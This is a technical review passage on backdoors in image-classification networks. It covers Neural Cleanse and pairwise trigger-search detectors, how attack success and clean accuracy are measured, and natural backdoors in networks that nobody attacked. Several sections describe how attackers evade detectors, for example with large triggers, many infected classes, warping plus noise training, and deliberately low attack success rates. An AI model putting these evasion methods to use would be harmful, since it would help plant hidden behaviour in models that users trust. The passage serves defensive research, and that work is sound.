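*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses the idea of a small trigger to test trained networks for backdoors. The defender needs the network and some clean labelled images, but does not have to choose r.

The test relies on two claims. The first is that if a trigger of some size makes the network classify images of every other class as t, the smallest trigger that does so is no larger, which is true by definition. The second is an assumption that a class without a backdoor needs a much larger trigger. Xiang and colleagues make the same assumption for pairs of classes.

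For each class i, the method looks for a mask m and pattern p that minimise

loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), i) + μ‖m‖₁,

over clean images x. The loss is large when the network is far from answering i, and the weight μ penalises large masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted μ during the search so that the trigger sent more than 99% of the clean images to class i.

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. The ℓ1 size of the change to the image is a different quantity, which for a colour image is at most 3‖m‖₁. A 3×3 patch has ‖m‖₁ = 9, while blending at λ = 0.1 on a 32×32 image gives about 102, so a faint pattern over the whole image counts as large.

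The search produces one mask size Lᵢ for each of the K classes. The detection rule is then:

1. Find the median of the K sizes.
2. Find the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median of the distances |Lᵢ − median|.
3. Compute each class's anomaly index, |Lᵢ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD). The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
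4. Flag class i as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and Lᵢ is below the median.

Suppose the ten sizes are 12, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75. The median is 61 and the MAD is 6.5, so the class with size 12 has an index of 49 / 9.64, or about 5.1, and the rule flags it. The class with size 75 has an index of about 1.5, and the rule would ignore it even if the index were above 2, because only small masks are suspicious.

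Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had a class with an index above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

The threshold of 2 applies to each class separately, so false alarms become more likely as classes are added. If the sizes on a clean network were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged, and a ten-class network would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. This is a rough model, but when Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 25 clean ten-class networks, it raised a false alarm on 16% of them.

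### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

Large triggers are harder to find because they no longer stand out from the masks for other classes. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white-square trigger on a network for German traffic signs, detection failed beyond 14×14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit varies with the task, and on the face-recognition network the method found triggers that covered up to 39% of the image.

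An attacker can also infect many classes at once. The rule compares classes with each other, so if many have small triggers, none looks unusual. On the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were backdoor targets. The rule caused this failure, since the search still found a small trigger for each infected class, and a cautious person looking at the sizes might have noticed.

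Triggers aimed at a single source class cause a different problem. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on images of all other classes, and one that works only on cars doesn't qualify. Xiang and colleagues tested this with their two CIFAR-10 patterns. Detection requires naming the right target:

| Backdoored networks (25 of each kind) | Detected by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|
| Four-pixel pattern, one class in S | 36% |
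| Chessboard pattern, one class in S | 16% |
| Chessboard pattern, all nine other classes in S | 100% |

These figures are for the standard ℓ1 version. A variant that penalised the ℓ2 size of the mask did better with a single source class, at 56% and 64%, but raised more false alarms. Xiang and colleagues were proposing a rival detector, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap between one source class and nine is large. Wang and colleagues had expected the problem and suggested searching separately for every pair of source and target classes, which they did successfully on one digit-recognition backdoor.

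Neural Cleanse can detect a warping trigger even though warping falls outside the masked form that its search uses. Nguyen and Tran found that it flagged their networks after ordinary poisoned training, because the networks had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping process, which a few scattered pixels could imitate. They then added training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp led to t. Neural Cleanse classified the resulting networks as clean on all four datasets they tried.

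The search can also fail to find a small trigger that exists. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, looked for a trigger that would make a CIFAR-10 network classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse's search changed 725 pixels and reached an ASR of 66%, while their own changed 39 pixels and reached 83%. They attribute Neural Cleanse's worse result to adjusting the mask and the pattern together, which leaves the search stuck at solutions with many faint changes. An ℓ1 penalty doesn't discourage such solutions, because a hundred mask values of 0.1 add the same penalty as ten values of 1.

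Nobody had planted a backdoor in that network, so its 39-pixel trigger also undermines the assumption that only tampered networks have small ones.

For a proof, the main limitation is that the search gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest working trigger. If the smallest mask it finds has size 60, a trigger of that size works on the images tested, but a smaller one may still exist. Proving that a network has no trigger up to a given size requires a lower bound, which an optimiser that stops at the best solution it has found doesn't provide.

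### Do norms measure the right thing?

Attackers want small triggers mainly because people might notice large ones, but a trigger's norm is a poor predictor of whether people will notice it. Chen, Liu and colleagues observed that random noise can be blended in more strongly than a Hello Kitty image before people notice it, so two triggers with the same λ can differ in visibility.

Nguyen and Tran tested visibility directly. They showed 40 people a mixture of original and altered traffic signs, after explaining how each attack worked, and asked which images were genuine:

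| Trigger | Altered images mistaken for genuine |
|---|---|
| Warping | 38.6% |
| Patch | 8.7% |
| Blending | 1.4% |

Warping was by far the hardest trigger to spot, yet it is the one with no useful norm bound. The test used only 25 original signs and one version of each attack, so it doesn't show that warping is always less visible than blending.

Conversely, a norm bound can exclude physical triggers that few people would find suspicious. A pair of glasses changes many pixels by large amounts and is in plain view, so a bound small enough to exclude ordinary visible changes would exclude the glasses too. Xiang and colleagues note that glasses have some drawbacks for the attacker, since a face-recognition system may forbid them and an innocent person may discover the backdoor by putting on a pair.

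Norm bounds are usually defended on the grounds that a proof has to cover every trigger in some explicit set, and "changes nobody would notice" does not define one. Manoj and Blum use such a bound in a theorem about linear classifiers, where the clean data has margin γ and the trigger moves each input by at most γ. If a classifier kept all the clean and poisoned training examples at least γ from its boundary, examples with opposite labels would be at least 2γ apart. But the trigger moves an input by at most γ before the attacker changes its label. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no linear classifier can therefore fit the whole training set with that margin, and the failure shows that something is wrong. The argument does not work without the limit on the trigger's size. Some certified detection methods also depend on an ℓ2 condition.

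This reply justifies an explicit set, but not necessarily one defined by a norm on pixel values. For warping, the set could contain every displacement field that moves no point by more than half a pixel. This set is as definite as an ℓ2 ball, and it includes the striped image's change of 27, which almost any sensible ℓ2 radius would exclude. However, it would need its own proof, which would not cover a sticker.

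## Attack success rate and clean accuracy as thresholds

A permitted trigger makes a network count as backdoored if the attack success rate meets the threshold a and clean accuracy meets the threshold c. Researchers calculate both rates in more than one way, and the choice of method can matter more than the thresholds.

### Which inputs count towards attack success

Papers disagree about which triggered inputs to test when they measure the ASR.

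The broadest definition of the ASR counts every input, including those that already belong to t. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses this definition. Guo and colleagues leave out the target class, as do Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. Xiang and colleagues, and Dey and Islam (2026) in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, test only images from the source classes, which matches the full definition.

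The narrowest choice is to test only source images that the network classified correctly before the trigger was added. Xiang and colleagues tried this in one version of their trigger search, because an attacker might ignore images that the network already misclassifies.

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs from ten equally common classes. The table compares a harmless trigger, which changes none of the classifier's predictions, with a trigger aimed at one source class. The second trigger sends 95% of the source class and 5% of each of the other eight non-target classes to the target class t. Images of class t are still classified as t.

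| Inputs tested | ASR, harmless trigger | ASR, trigger aimed at one class |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 10% | 23.5% |
| All inputs outside the target class | 0% | 15% |
| Source class only | 0% | 95% |
| Source class, if correct before the trigger | 0% | 95% |

The harmless trigger scores 10% in the first row because one input in ten belongs to t and the network still labels it correctly. ASR over all inputs counts these correct answers as successful attacks, which makes it a poor measure. With two equally common classes, the same trigger would score 50%. An ASR of 90% over all inputs can therefore mean that the attack succeeds on 88.9% of inputs outside the target class when there are ten classes, but on only 80% when there are two.

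The 15% in the second row is the average (95 + 8 × 5)/9. At a = 90%, this attack counts as a backdoor only if the test is limited to the source class.

The last two rows differ when a network already confuses the source class with the target. In Dey and Islam's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained on correct labels assigned 0.1% of triggered trucks to "deer" and 6.1% of triggered dogs to "cat". A trigger with no effect on dogs would therefore have an ASR of about 6% over the whole source class, but 0% over the dogs that the network had classified correctly.

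Testing only the images that the network classifies correctly makes the test set depend on the network. If a network recognises only 10 stop signs in 1,000 and a trigger makes it classify 9 of those 10 as speed limits, the ASR is 90%, although the trigger affected fewer than 1% of the signs. It seems safer to test the whole source class and report the honest network's rate alongside.

### Why it is enough to check single source classes

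Checking each source class separately is enough because the ASR over S is a weighted average of the single-class rates.

Fix a trigger τ and a target t. For each class s, let pₛ = Pr[y = s] and Aₛ = Pr[f(τ(x)) = t | y = s].

1. The ASR over S is Pr[f(τ(x)) = t and y ∈ S] / Pr[y ∈ S].
2. Each input has exactly one true class, so the numerator is the sum of pₛAₛ over the classes in S, and the denominator is the sum of pₛ.
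3. The ASR over S is therefore an average of the rates Aₛ, with weights proportional to pₛ.
4. An average cannot exceed its largest term. If Aₛ < a for every s in S, the ASR over S is also below a.

If no permitted trigger reaches the attack success threshold a on any of the K(K − 1) source-target pairs (s, t), then none reaches it on any set of source classes for any target.

The reverse does not hold, because the average can be low even when the rate on one class is high. With nine equally common source classes, showing that no class reaches 90% by bounding the average requires proving that the average is below 10%.

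Single-class rates also do not depend on how common each class is, whereas an average over several classes can change with the class mix. A proof about stop signs still holds if they are rarer on the road than in the test set, provided stop signs look the same in both.

### How Xiang and colleagues search the pairs

Xiang and colleagues' detector searches these pairs, so it can identify the source class as well as the target. The defender needs the network and some clean images of every class. With ten classes, the method has four steps.

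1. For each of the 90 pairs, start with a blank pattern v and adjust it repeatedly to raise the network's average probability for t on clean images of s. Stop when a share π of those images go to t. The main experiments used π = 0.8.
2. Record 1/‖v‖ for each pair, so that unusually small patterns give unusually large numbers.
3. Set aside the nine largest numbers, since a backdoor with one target can have up to nine source classes. Fit a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, to the other 81, with a correction for having removed the largest values.
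4. Calculate the probability that the largest of 90 draws from this distribution would be at least as large as the largest number recorded. If it is below 5%, report a backdoor and name that pair.

They tested the detector on 100 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 clean images per class. The attacks with a single source class made the networks classify cars as trucks. Success on a backdoored network required naming a correct source class as well as the target:

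| Networks (25 of each kind) | ℓ2 version | ℓ1 version | ℓ2 version without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel pattern, one source class | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Chessboard pattern, one source class | 92% | 92% | 44% |
| Chessboard pattern, nine source classes | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Clean networks, correctly passed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives the results of fitting the distribution to all 90 numbers. The backdoor's values then distort the estimate of what is normal, and the detector misses about half the attacks.

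Whenever the detector named a wrong source class, the trigger also worked on more than 88.4% of that class's images. Poisoning only images of cars often made a network classify triggered images from other classes as "truck" too, which Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage". It is debatable whether the detector's answers were wrong, because at a = 85% the full definition counts such a network as backdoored for those classes too, whatever the attacker intended.

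The share π serves the same purpose as a in the full definition, and its exact value had little effect on detection. On the networks with the four-pixel pattern, detection never fell below 80% as π varied from 0.4 to 0.9.

The search can also find a smaller trigger than the attacker's. In one test, the attacker used a chessboard with an ℓ2 size of 1.2, about as large as the patterns needed for pairs without a backdoor. The search found chessboards of size about 0.1 that still moved 80% of the source images, and the detector flagged all 25 networks. At a = 80%, these networks are backdoored at an r much smaller than the size of the attacker's trigger, at least on the images searched.

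Similar classes can cause false alarms. If a network already labels some dogs as cats, the search has fewer dog images left to move into the cat class, so a smaller pattern is enough. One version of the detector corrects for this using the network's errors on clean images. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction doesn't help with similar classes that the network rarely confuses.

The search took about 12 minutes per network. At the same speed per pair, searching all 999,000 pairs in a network with 1,000 classes would take about 90 days. As with the search in Neural Cleanse, failing to find a small pattern would not prove that none exists.

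### Three forms of the clean condition

The full definition sets an absolute minimum c for clean accuracy, which anyone with labelled test data can check. Xu and colleagues use such a minimum in their defence, which stops fine-tuning the network if clean accuracy falls below a set level. But a sensible c depends on the task. A clean accuracy of 89% is normal for the *BadNets* traffic-sign networks but would be alarming for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

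Fu and colleagues use a second form, which lets clean accuracy fall at most d below that of a reference network f₀ trained on clean data. Once the accuracy of f₀ is known, subtracting d gives an absolute minimum, so this form differs from the first only in how the minimum is set. Guo and colleagues also compare the two networks, but they require only that the accuracies be similar and don't give a value for d.

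The choice of d can still decide the result. Dey and Islam studied FLIP, an attack that changes training labels but not images. Their network trained on correct labels had a clean accuracy of 92.6%. After FLIP changed 3% of the labels, clean accuracy averaged 89.5% over three training runs, and the ASR averaged 99.7%. The drop of 3.1 points is acceptable at d = 5 points but not at d = 2 points.

The strictest form, as in the definition by Chen and colleagues, requires f and f₀ to give the same answer on every clean input. A looser version lets them disagree on at most a fraction ε of them. Their clean accuracies then differ by at most ε, because any input on which they agree counts the same toward both accuracies.

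However, two networks with equal accuracy can give different answers. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 20%. Requiring identical answers is too strict for a poisoned network, but it makes sense when an attacker edits a finished network, because the original network is an obvious reference.

### What overall accuracy can hide

Clean accuracy is also a weighted average over classes, so a large loss in one class may barely change it. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that losing δ points in one of C equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only δ/C. A ten-point loss in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by one point if there are ten classes, and by a tenth of a point if there are 100. A gain in another class can offset the loss completely.

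They measured such losses by comparing backdoored networks before and after a defence repaired them, so their figures describe damage done by repairs, not by attacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, one pruning method lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered the target class's accuracy by 52 points. Another method reduced the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions. Checking only the target class would not have been enough, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, it was never the class that lost most.

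Some of the smaller losses may be noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair leaves every class's true accuracy unchanged but switches 15 test images in each class from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The typical net change in a class would be about 4 images, and the worst of the 100 classes would appear to lose about 10 points. A loss of 52 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

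A stricter condition would require clean accuracy of at least c in every class: Pr[f(x) = y | y = k] ≥ c for each k. This is useful for claiming that an attack is hard to notice or that a repair did no harm. Like raising c, it does not strengthen a claim that a network has no backdoor.

### Why the two thresholds are separate

A broken network that labels everything a speed limit, the attacker's target class, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. With ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy is 10%, so the two rates average 55%. A perfect classifier whose output is unaffected by the trigger has a clean accuracy of 100% and an ASR of 0%, which average 50%. Ranking by the average would therefore make the broken network the more successful backdoor. Requiring each rate to be at least 90% excludes both networks.

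Using the same number for both thresholds is also awkward, because clean accuracy and attack success rate have different upper limits. On a hard task, a network without a backdoor may be right only 75% of the time, while a backdoor works on 99% of triggered inputs. A shared threshold of 90% would then exclude every network, and one of 70% would be a low standard for the attack.

Even separate thresholds can fail when classes are unequal in size. If 95% of inputs belong to t, a classifier that always outputs t has a clean accuracy of 95% and an ASR of 100%. It qualifies as backdoored at a = c = 90%, although its output doesn't depend on the input. Requiring a minimum clean accuracy for every class excludes it, because its accuracy on every class except t is zero.

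Evaluating a defence also requires both measurements, since a defence can remove a backdoor by destroying the network's clean accuracy. In the experiments in *SoK*, the defences with the lowest ASR against the hardest triggers on CIFAR-100 reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. *SoK* also reviewed 183 defence papers. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported an ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Clean accuracy may not apply to the defences that only detect backdoors, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

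### Estimating the rates from test data

The true ASR is a probability over D, and a test gives only an estimate. Let A be the true ASR of a fixed trigger and Â the rate measured on n independent source-class inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr[|Â − A| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The derivation is short.

1. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the attack works on input i and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality and independence give Pr[Â − A ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−λnε) × (E[exp(λ(X − A))])ⁿ, where X stands for any one of the Xᵢ.
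2. Because X lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most exp(λ²/8). This step is known as Hoeffding's lemma.
3. Setting λ = 4ε gives a bound of exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, which accounts for the factor of 2.

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side of the inequality is 5%, which gives a margin of ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). Xiang et al. and Dey and Islam both use 1,000 test images for attacks with one source class, so the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A measured ASR of 95% is therefore good evidence that the true rate exceeds 90%, but a measured 93% is not, because the true rate could be as low as 88.7%.

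The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. A balanced ten-class test set of 1,000 images contains 100 from each source class, which gives a margin of 13.6 points. For all 90 pair rates to fall within the margin simultaneously, it must be wider than for a single pair, about 6.4 points with 1,000 images per class.

Hoeffding's bound is needlessly wide when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on all 1,000 inputs, an exact calculation gives 95% confidence that the true ASR is below 0.3%. The limit is much looser for small tests. Xiang and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms on 25 clean networks, but by the same calculation its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%.

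These margins assume independent inputs, so a thousand video frames of the same stop sign would not count as a thousand inputs. They also apply to a single trained network. When Dey and Islam repeated FLIP with a small patch as the trigger, they measured an ASR of 32.4%. The original paper had reported 99.9%, and sampling error in the test images cannot explain the difference.

The ASR of a trigger found by search needs to be measured on images that weren't used in the search. Suppose someone tries 10,000 triggers on the same ten images, and each trigger has a true ASR of 50%. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working on all ten images, so about ten triggers should appear to have an ASR of 100%. Testing the chosen trigger on new images removes this bias, because those images played no part in the choice. Repeatedly adding data until the result looks good creates a similar bias, which sequential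 tests for the absence of a backdoor have to correct.

Xiang and colleagues measure the 80% rate in their search on the same images they use to find the pattern. This is fine for their detector, which judges pairs by the size of the pattern, but claiming that the pattern has an ASR of 80% would require testing it on other images.

### Thresholds in recent evaluations

Song and colleagues accept a repaired network only if its ASR is at most 10%. They give no reason for this threshold where they introduce it, and how much a backdoor can raise the ASR without exceeding it depends on the classes involved. If the rates that Dey and Islam measured on networks without backdoors applied, a truck-to-deer backdoor could add almost ten points and still pass, while a dog-to-cat backdoor could add only about four. If ASR is measured over all inputs, including those already in the target class, a perfect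 ten-class network without a backdoor would have an ASR of exactly 10%.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows the defences it tests to reduce clean accuracy by at most 5%. For pruning, it gives the reason that removing too much of a network eliminates the backdoor but leaves the network unusable. This is a good argument for having a limit, but it doesn't explain why 5% is better than 2%.

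Attack papers often report an ASR above 90%, so attack researchers would see a network with an ASR of 40% as a failed attack, while defense researchers would see it as a failed repair. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) shows that attackers can lower the ASR on purpose to evade detectors, so any threshold a excludes some backdoors.

Lowering the threshold a covers more of these backdoors, but if a falls below the rate at which an honestly trained network makes the same error, that network also counts as backdoored. At a = 5%, this would include the honestly trained network that labelled 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

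## Why a network that nobody attacked can meet the definition

If the attack success threshold a is very low, an honestly trained network can count as backdoored because of its ordinary errors. Raising the threshold excludes those cases, but some untampered networks still meet the definition at 80% or 90% because they have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the full definition does not depend on how a weakness arose.

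### Triggers chosen separately for each input

Suppose first that 𝒯 contains every function that changes an input by at most r. The highest possible ASR is then the share of source inputs for which some change within r makes f output t. One trigger in 𝒯 can succeed on all of these inputs, because it can change each input differently, and no trigger in 𝒯 can succeed on the others.

The success condition therefore measures ordinary adversarial vulnerability, regardless of how f was trained. Suppose a network trained without any attack has clean accuracy of at least c. If 95% of stop signs have a change within r that makes the network classify them as "speed limit", the network is backdoored at a = 90%.

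*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) leaves general input-specific triggers out of its definition. Pham and Sun point out that proving a network has no such triggers would include proving *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer.

### One fixed pattern for every input

Requiring the same pattern v for every input is much stricter, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the usual definition of a *universal adversarial perturbation*: a pattern v of limited norm for which f(x + v) ≠ f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition has no target class, so such a pattern need not be a backdoor trigger. If v changes a ten-class network's answer on 90% of inputs, that guarantees only that some class receives at least 9% of all inputs.

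*Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) defines a targeted version, in which v must send most inputs to a chosen class t. If a = 1 − δ and r equals the limit on v, this nearly matches the full definition's first two conditions for an added pattern. The main difference is that the targeted version has no set of source classes.

Honestly trained networks have targeted patterns. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) reports them for every class of CIFAR-10. At a perturbation rate of 5%, the patterns were almost imperceptible and worked on more than 80% of images, including test images not used to make them. Above 10%, they worked on nearly all images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports an average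 success rate of 66.57% over ten target classes, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Small patches can work too. Pham and Sun searched for 3×3 patches, which cover about 1% of the image, on six networks they had trained on clean images of handwritten digits. In one network, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, they found a patch for target 2 and another for target 5 that met the required success rate of 80%. They call this "slightly surprising" and suggest that universal adversarial perturbations, together with the fairly low threshold, may explain it.

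The reported results do not include exact success rates, and they cover only images outside the target class that the network classified correctly without the patch. The network's clean accuracy was at least 90%, so the attack success rate over all images outside the target class could be as low as about 71%.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger search, which covered 56 models trained without poison and found at least one "natural backdoor" in each, 315 in total. In the most striking example, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made an ImageNet network give the target answer on 93.82% of 50,000 validation images. Some of the 315 backdoors have triggers that vary from input to input, but this patch is a fixed pattern, and it meets the success condition at a = 90%.

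### Three responses to natural triggers

One way to fix the definition is to require that the trigger fail on a clean reference network f₀. Whether a network counts as backdoored then depends on which clean network is the reference. In the invented two-coordinate example, the true class depends only on x₁, and x₂ is 0 on every clean input. Suppose two training runs that nobody attacked produce f, which assigns t when x₁ + 9x₂ > 0, and f₀, which assigns t when x₁ − 9x₂ > 0. Both are perfectly accurate on clean inputs. Adding 0.2 to both coordinates makes f assign t to every source input, while f₀ assigns t to none, so f counts as backdoored. If f is the reference instead, adding 0.2 to x₁ and subtracting 0.2 from x₂ makes f₀ count as backdoored.

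The comparison can also miss a real attack. If f and f₀ were both trained on the same poisoned dataset, the trigger works on both, so neither counts as backdoored.

A second way to fix the definition is to require evidence that someone planted the trigger, but a user who downloads a finished network may be able to examine only its behaviour.

A network's behaviour does not reliably show whether someone planted a backdoor in it. A planted trigger can be larger than a natural one. The natural ImageNet patch, for example, had about a fifth of the area of the planted patch that Tao and colleagues compared it with. Another possible sign of a planted backdoor is that ordinary adversarial changes to clean images lead to the target class unusually often. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found this in backdoored networks and based a defence on it. But in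 *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the target class was among the least common wrong answers under untargeted adversarial attacks.

A definition that requires evidence of planting also excludes weaknesses that are just as dangerous. An attacker who finds the natural ImageNet patch can use it in the same way as a planted trigger.

Tao and colleagues take the remaining option and define a backdoor by behaviour, accepting that some networks nobody attacked will have one. Under their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor if a single trigger function makes it classify most inputs of one class as another, without changing how a person would classify them. Like a software vulnerability, a backdoor counts whether or not anyone put it there deliberately. Since nobody can compute how a person would classify every image, their practical version instead limits how far the trigger can change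 an image, measured in pixel values or in some other description of the image.

A behavioural definition suits proofs that a network has no backdoor, because ruling out every τ in 𝒯 rules out both planted and natural triggers. But under this definition, finding a trigger does not show that anyone attacked the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* raises a related concern, that natural vulnerabilities may cause detectors to flag clean models. A user might reasonably reject such a model anyway, but would need other evidence to accuse its supplier.

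### Backdoors and natural features in training data

The same difficulty arises when a defender inspects the training set instead of the network. In one experiment in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to answer "cat". Some triggers work even when nobody has tampered with the training set. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make the network answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture of another animal makes "deer" more likely.

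The paper concludes that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Suppose an attacker and an honest photographer could have produced the same dataset, in which some of the cats wear hats. A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Requiring the trigger to preserve the true label doesn't help, because pasting a natural feature such as antlers onto an image of a horse also leaves the true label unchanged.

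Some backdoors can still be easy to find. A yellow square that appears only on stop signs labelled as speed limits is suspicious, but only because people assume that datasets nobody has tampered with rarely contain such a pattern of errors.

The assumption that *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* adds is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the average model output on images with φ when exactly k training examples have it, where a higher output means a better fit to the label in the dataset. For poisoned examples, that is the attacker's label. The strength of φ at k is

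s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that if p training examples contain the trigger, the trigger's strength at αp exceeds that of every other feature present in p examples by at least some δ > 0. Here α is the share of the training set used in each training run.

The justification has two parts. First, a successful attack makes g(0) small and g(p) large, so the average strength over the p steps, (g(p) − g(0))/p, is large, and at least one step must be at least as strong as the average. Second, if another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

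The first part shows only that the trigger is strong at *some* k, which need not be αp. This gap mattered in the paper's experiments. For each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the experimenters trained 100,000 networks on random subsets, at first with α = 50%. In seven versions, the trigger's estimated strength was higher on a random poisoned example than on a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, which had dirty labels and 5% poison, the figure was 60.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

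The network could learn the trigger from half of that poison, so adding more had almost no effect, and the strength at αp was close to zero. Reducing α to 30% raised the figure to 99.34%. The assumption can therefore fail when the attacker uses more poison than necessary, and a defender who doesn't know p may not know which α to choose.

### How a small trigger can coexist with robustness

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* assumes that a backdoored network is robust around both the clean input x and the triggered input τ(x). For some ε > 0, a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps the answer at x correct and the answer at τ(x) equal to t, each with probability at least 1 − η. The assumption seems reasonable because a practical trigger has to survive image compression and the network has to work normally on clean data.

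But if the trigger changes x by an amount of size ρ ≤ ε, the assumption looks contradictory. Adding that change to x makes f output t, and subtracting it from τ(x) restores the correct output, so f does not seem robust around either point.

The paper replies that robustness is required only for *most* changes, and the trigger is an exception. It adds that such an exception would be impossible in a low-dimensional space but is ordinary in a high-dimensional one. The paper specifies neither a norm nor a probability distribution for δ, so the claim can't be checked as it stands.

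One way to make it checkable is to draw δ uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The balls around x and τ(x) overlap, and f gives each point in the overlap only one answer. That answer is wrong for at least one of the two balls. Since each ball allows wrong answers on at most a share η of its volume, the overlap can fill at most 2η of a ball. A flat boundary halfway between x and τ(x) reaches this limit exactly, so the smallest possible η is half the overlap:

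| Input dimensions | Smallest η if ρ = ε | Smallest η if ρ = ε/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 100 | Below 0.0001% | 31% |
| 3,072 (a 32×32 colour image) | Practically 0 | 0.3% |

The reply therefore works for random noise of this kind. In 3,072 dimensions, a network can behave correctly under 99.7% of random changes around both points and still have a trigger a tenth of the size of ε.

However, robustness to random noise is much weaker than robustness to *every* change of size up to ε, and only the stronger property would rule the trigger out. The result also depends on how δ is drawn. If yellow notes often appear on stop signs in ordinary use, the trigger is no longer rare, and the network may not be robust around x.

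### Other triggers after the known one stops working

A robust trigger cannot be the only one that works, because most slightly altered copies of it work too. Very different triggers may also work. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes alternative triggers found without access to the original trigger or the training data.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests such alternative triggers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It uses two network designs and four kinds of backdoor trigger: a patch, blending, warping and an "input-aware" pattern generated for each image. Before any defence, alternatives that changed each pixel value by at most 32/255 had ASRs between 63% and 100%. On one CIFAR-10 network with a warping backdoor, the attacker's trigger had an ASR of 60.29%, while the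 alternatives reached 100%. At a = 90%, testing only the attacker's trigger would have missed this backdoor.

The paper then repaired backdoored networks. One defence, BAN, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and another, NAD, retrains it to imitate a clean network. These are the success rates afterwards for one network design on CIFAR-10:

| Backdoor | Known trigger, BAN | Alternatives, BAN | Known trigger, NAD | Alternatives, NAD |
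|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blending | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A trigger that had no effect would score about 10% if the test includes images already in the target class, as it appears to here. Most of the known triggers had therefore stopped working. The alternative triggers still succeeded on most images, although none in the table exceeded 90%, the level the paper's introduction reports.

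A third defence, *unlearning*, retrains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. It reduced the known trigger's ASR to near chance, except for input-aware triggers, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Even after the same CIFAR-10 design unlearned these alternatives, a new search limited to changes of at most 8/255 found others that worked on 95% to 99% of images for the patch, warping and blending backdoors. For the input-aware backdoor, the rate was only 10% at that limit but 74% at 32/255.

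The paper attributes these results to a backdoor that survives the repair, but it lacks an important control because it did not run the search for alternative triggers on clean networks. It tested those networks only with the known triggers, found success rates near chance, and concluded that they have "no inherent backdoor region". The alternative triggers are input-specific, and untampered CIFAR-10 networks can be highly vulnerable even to a single fixed pattern. Some of the success after repair may therefore be ordinary adversarial vulnerability. The search does favour changes that affect the network's internal features in the same way as the original trigger, which is some evidence for the paper's interpretation, but running the search on clean networks would be a better test.

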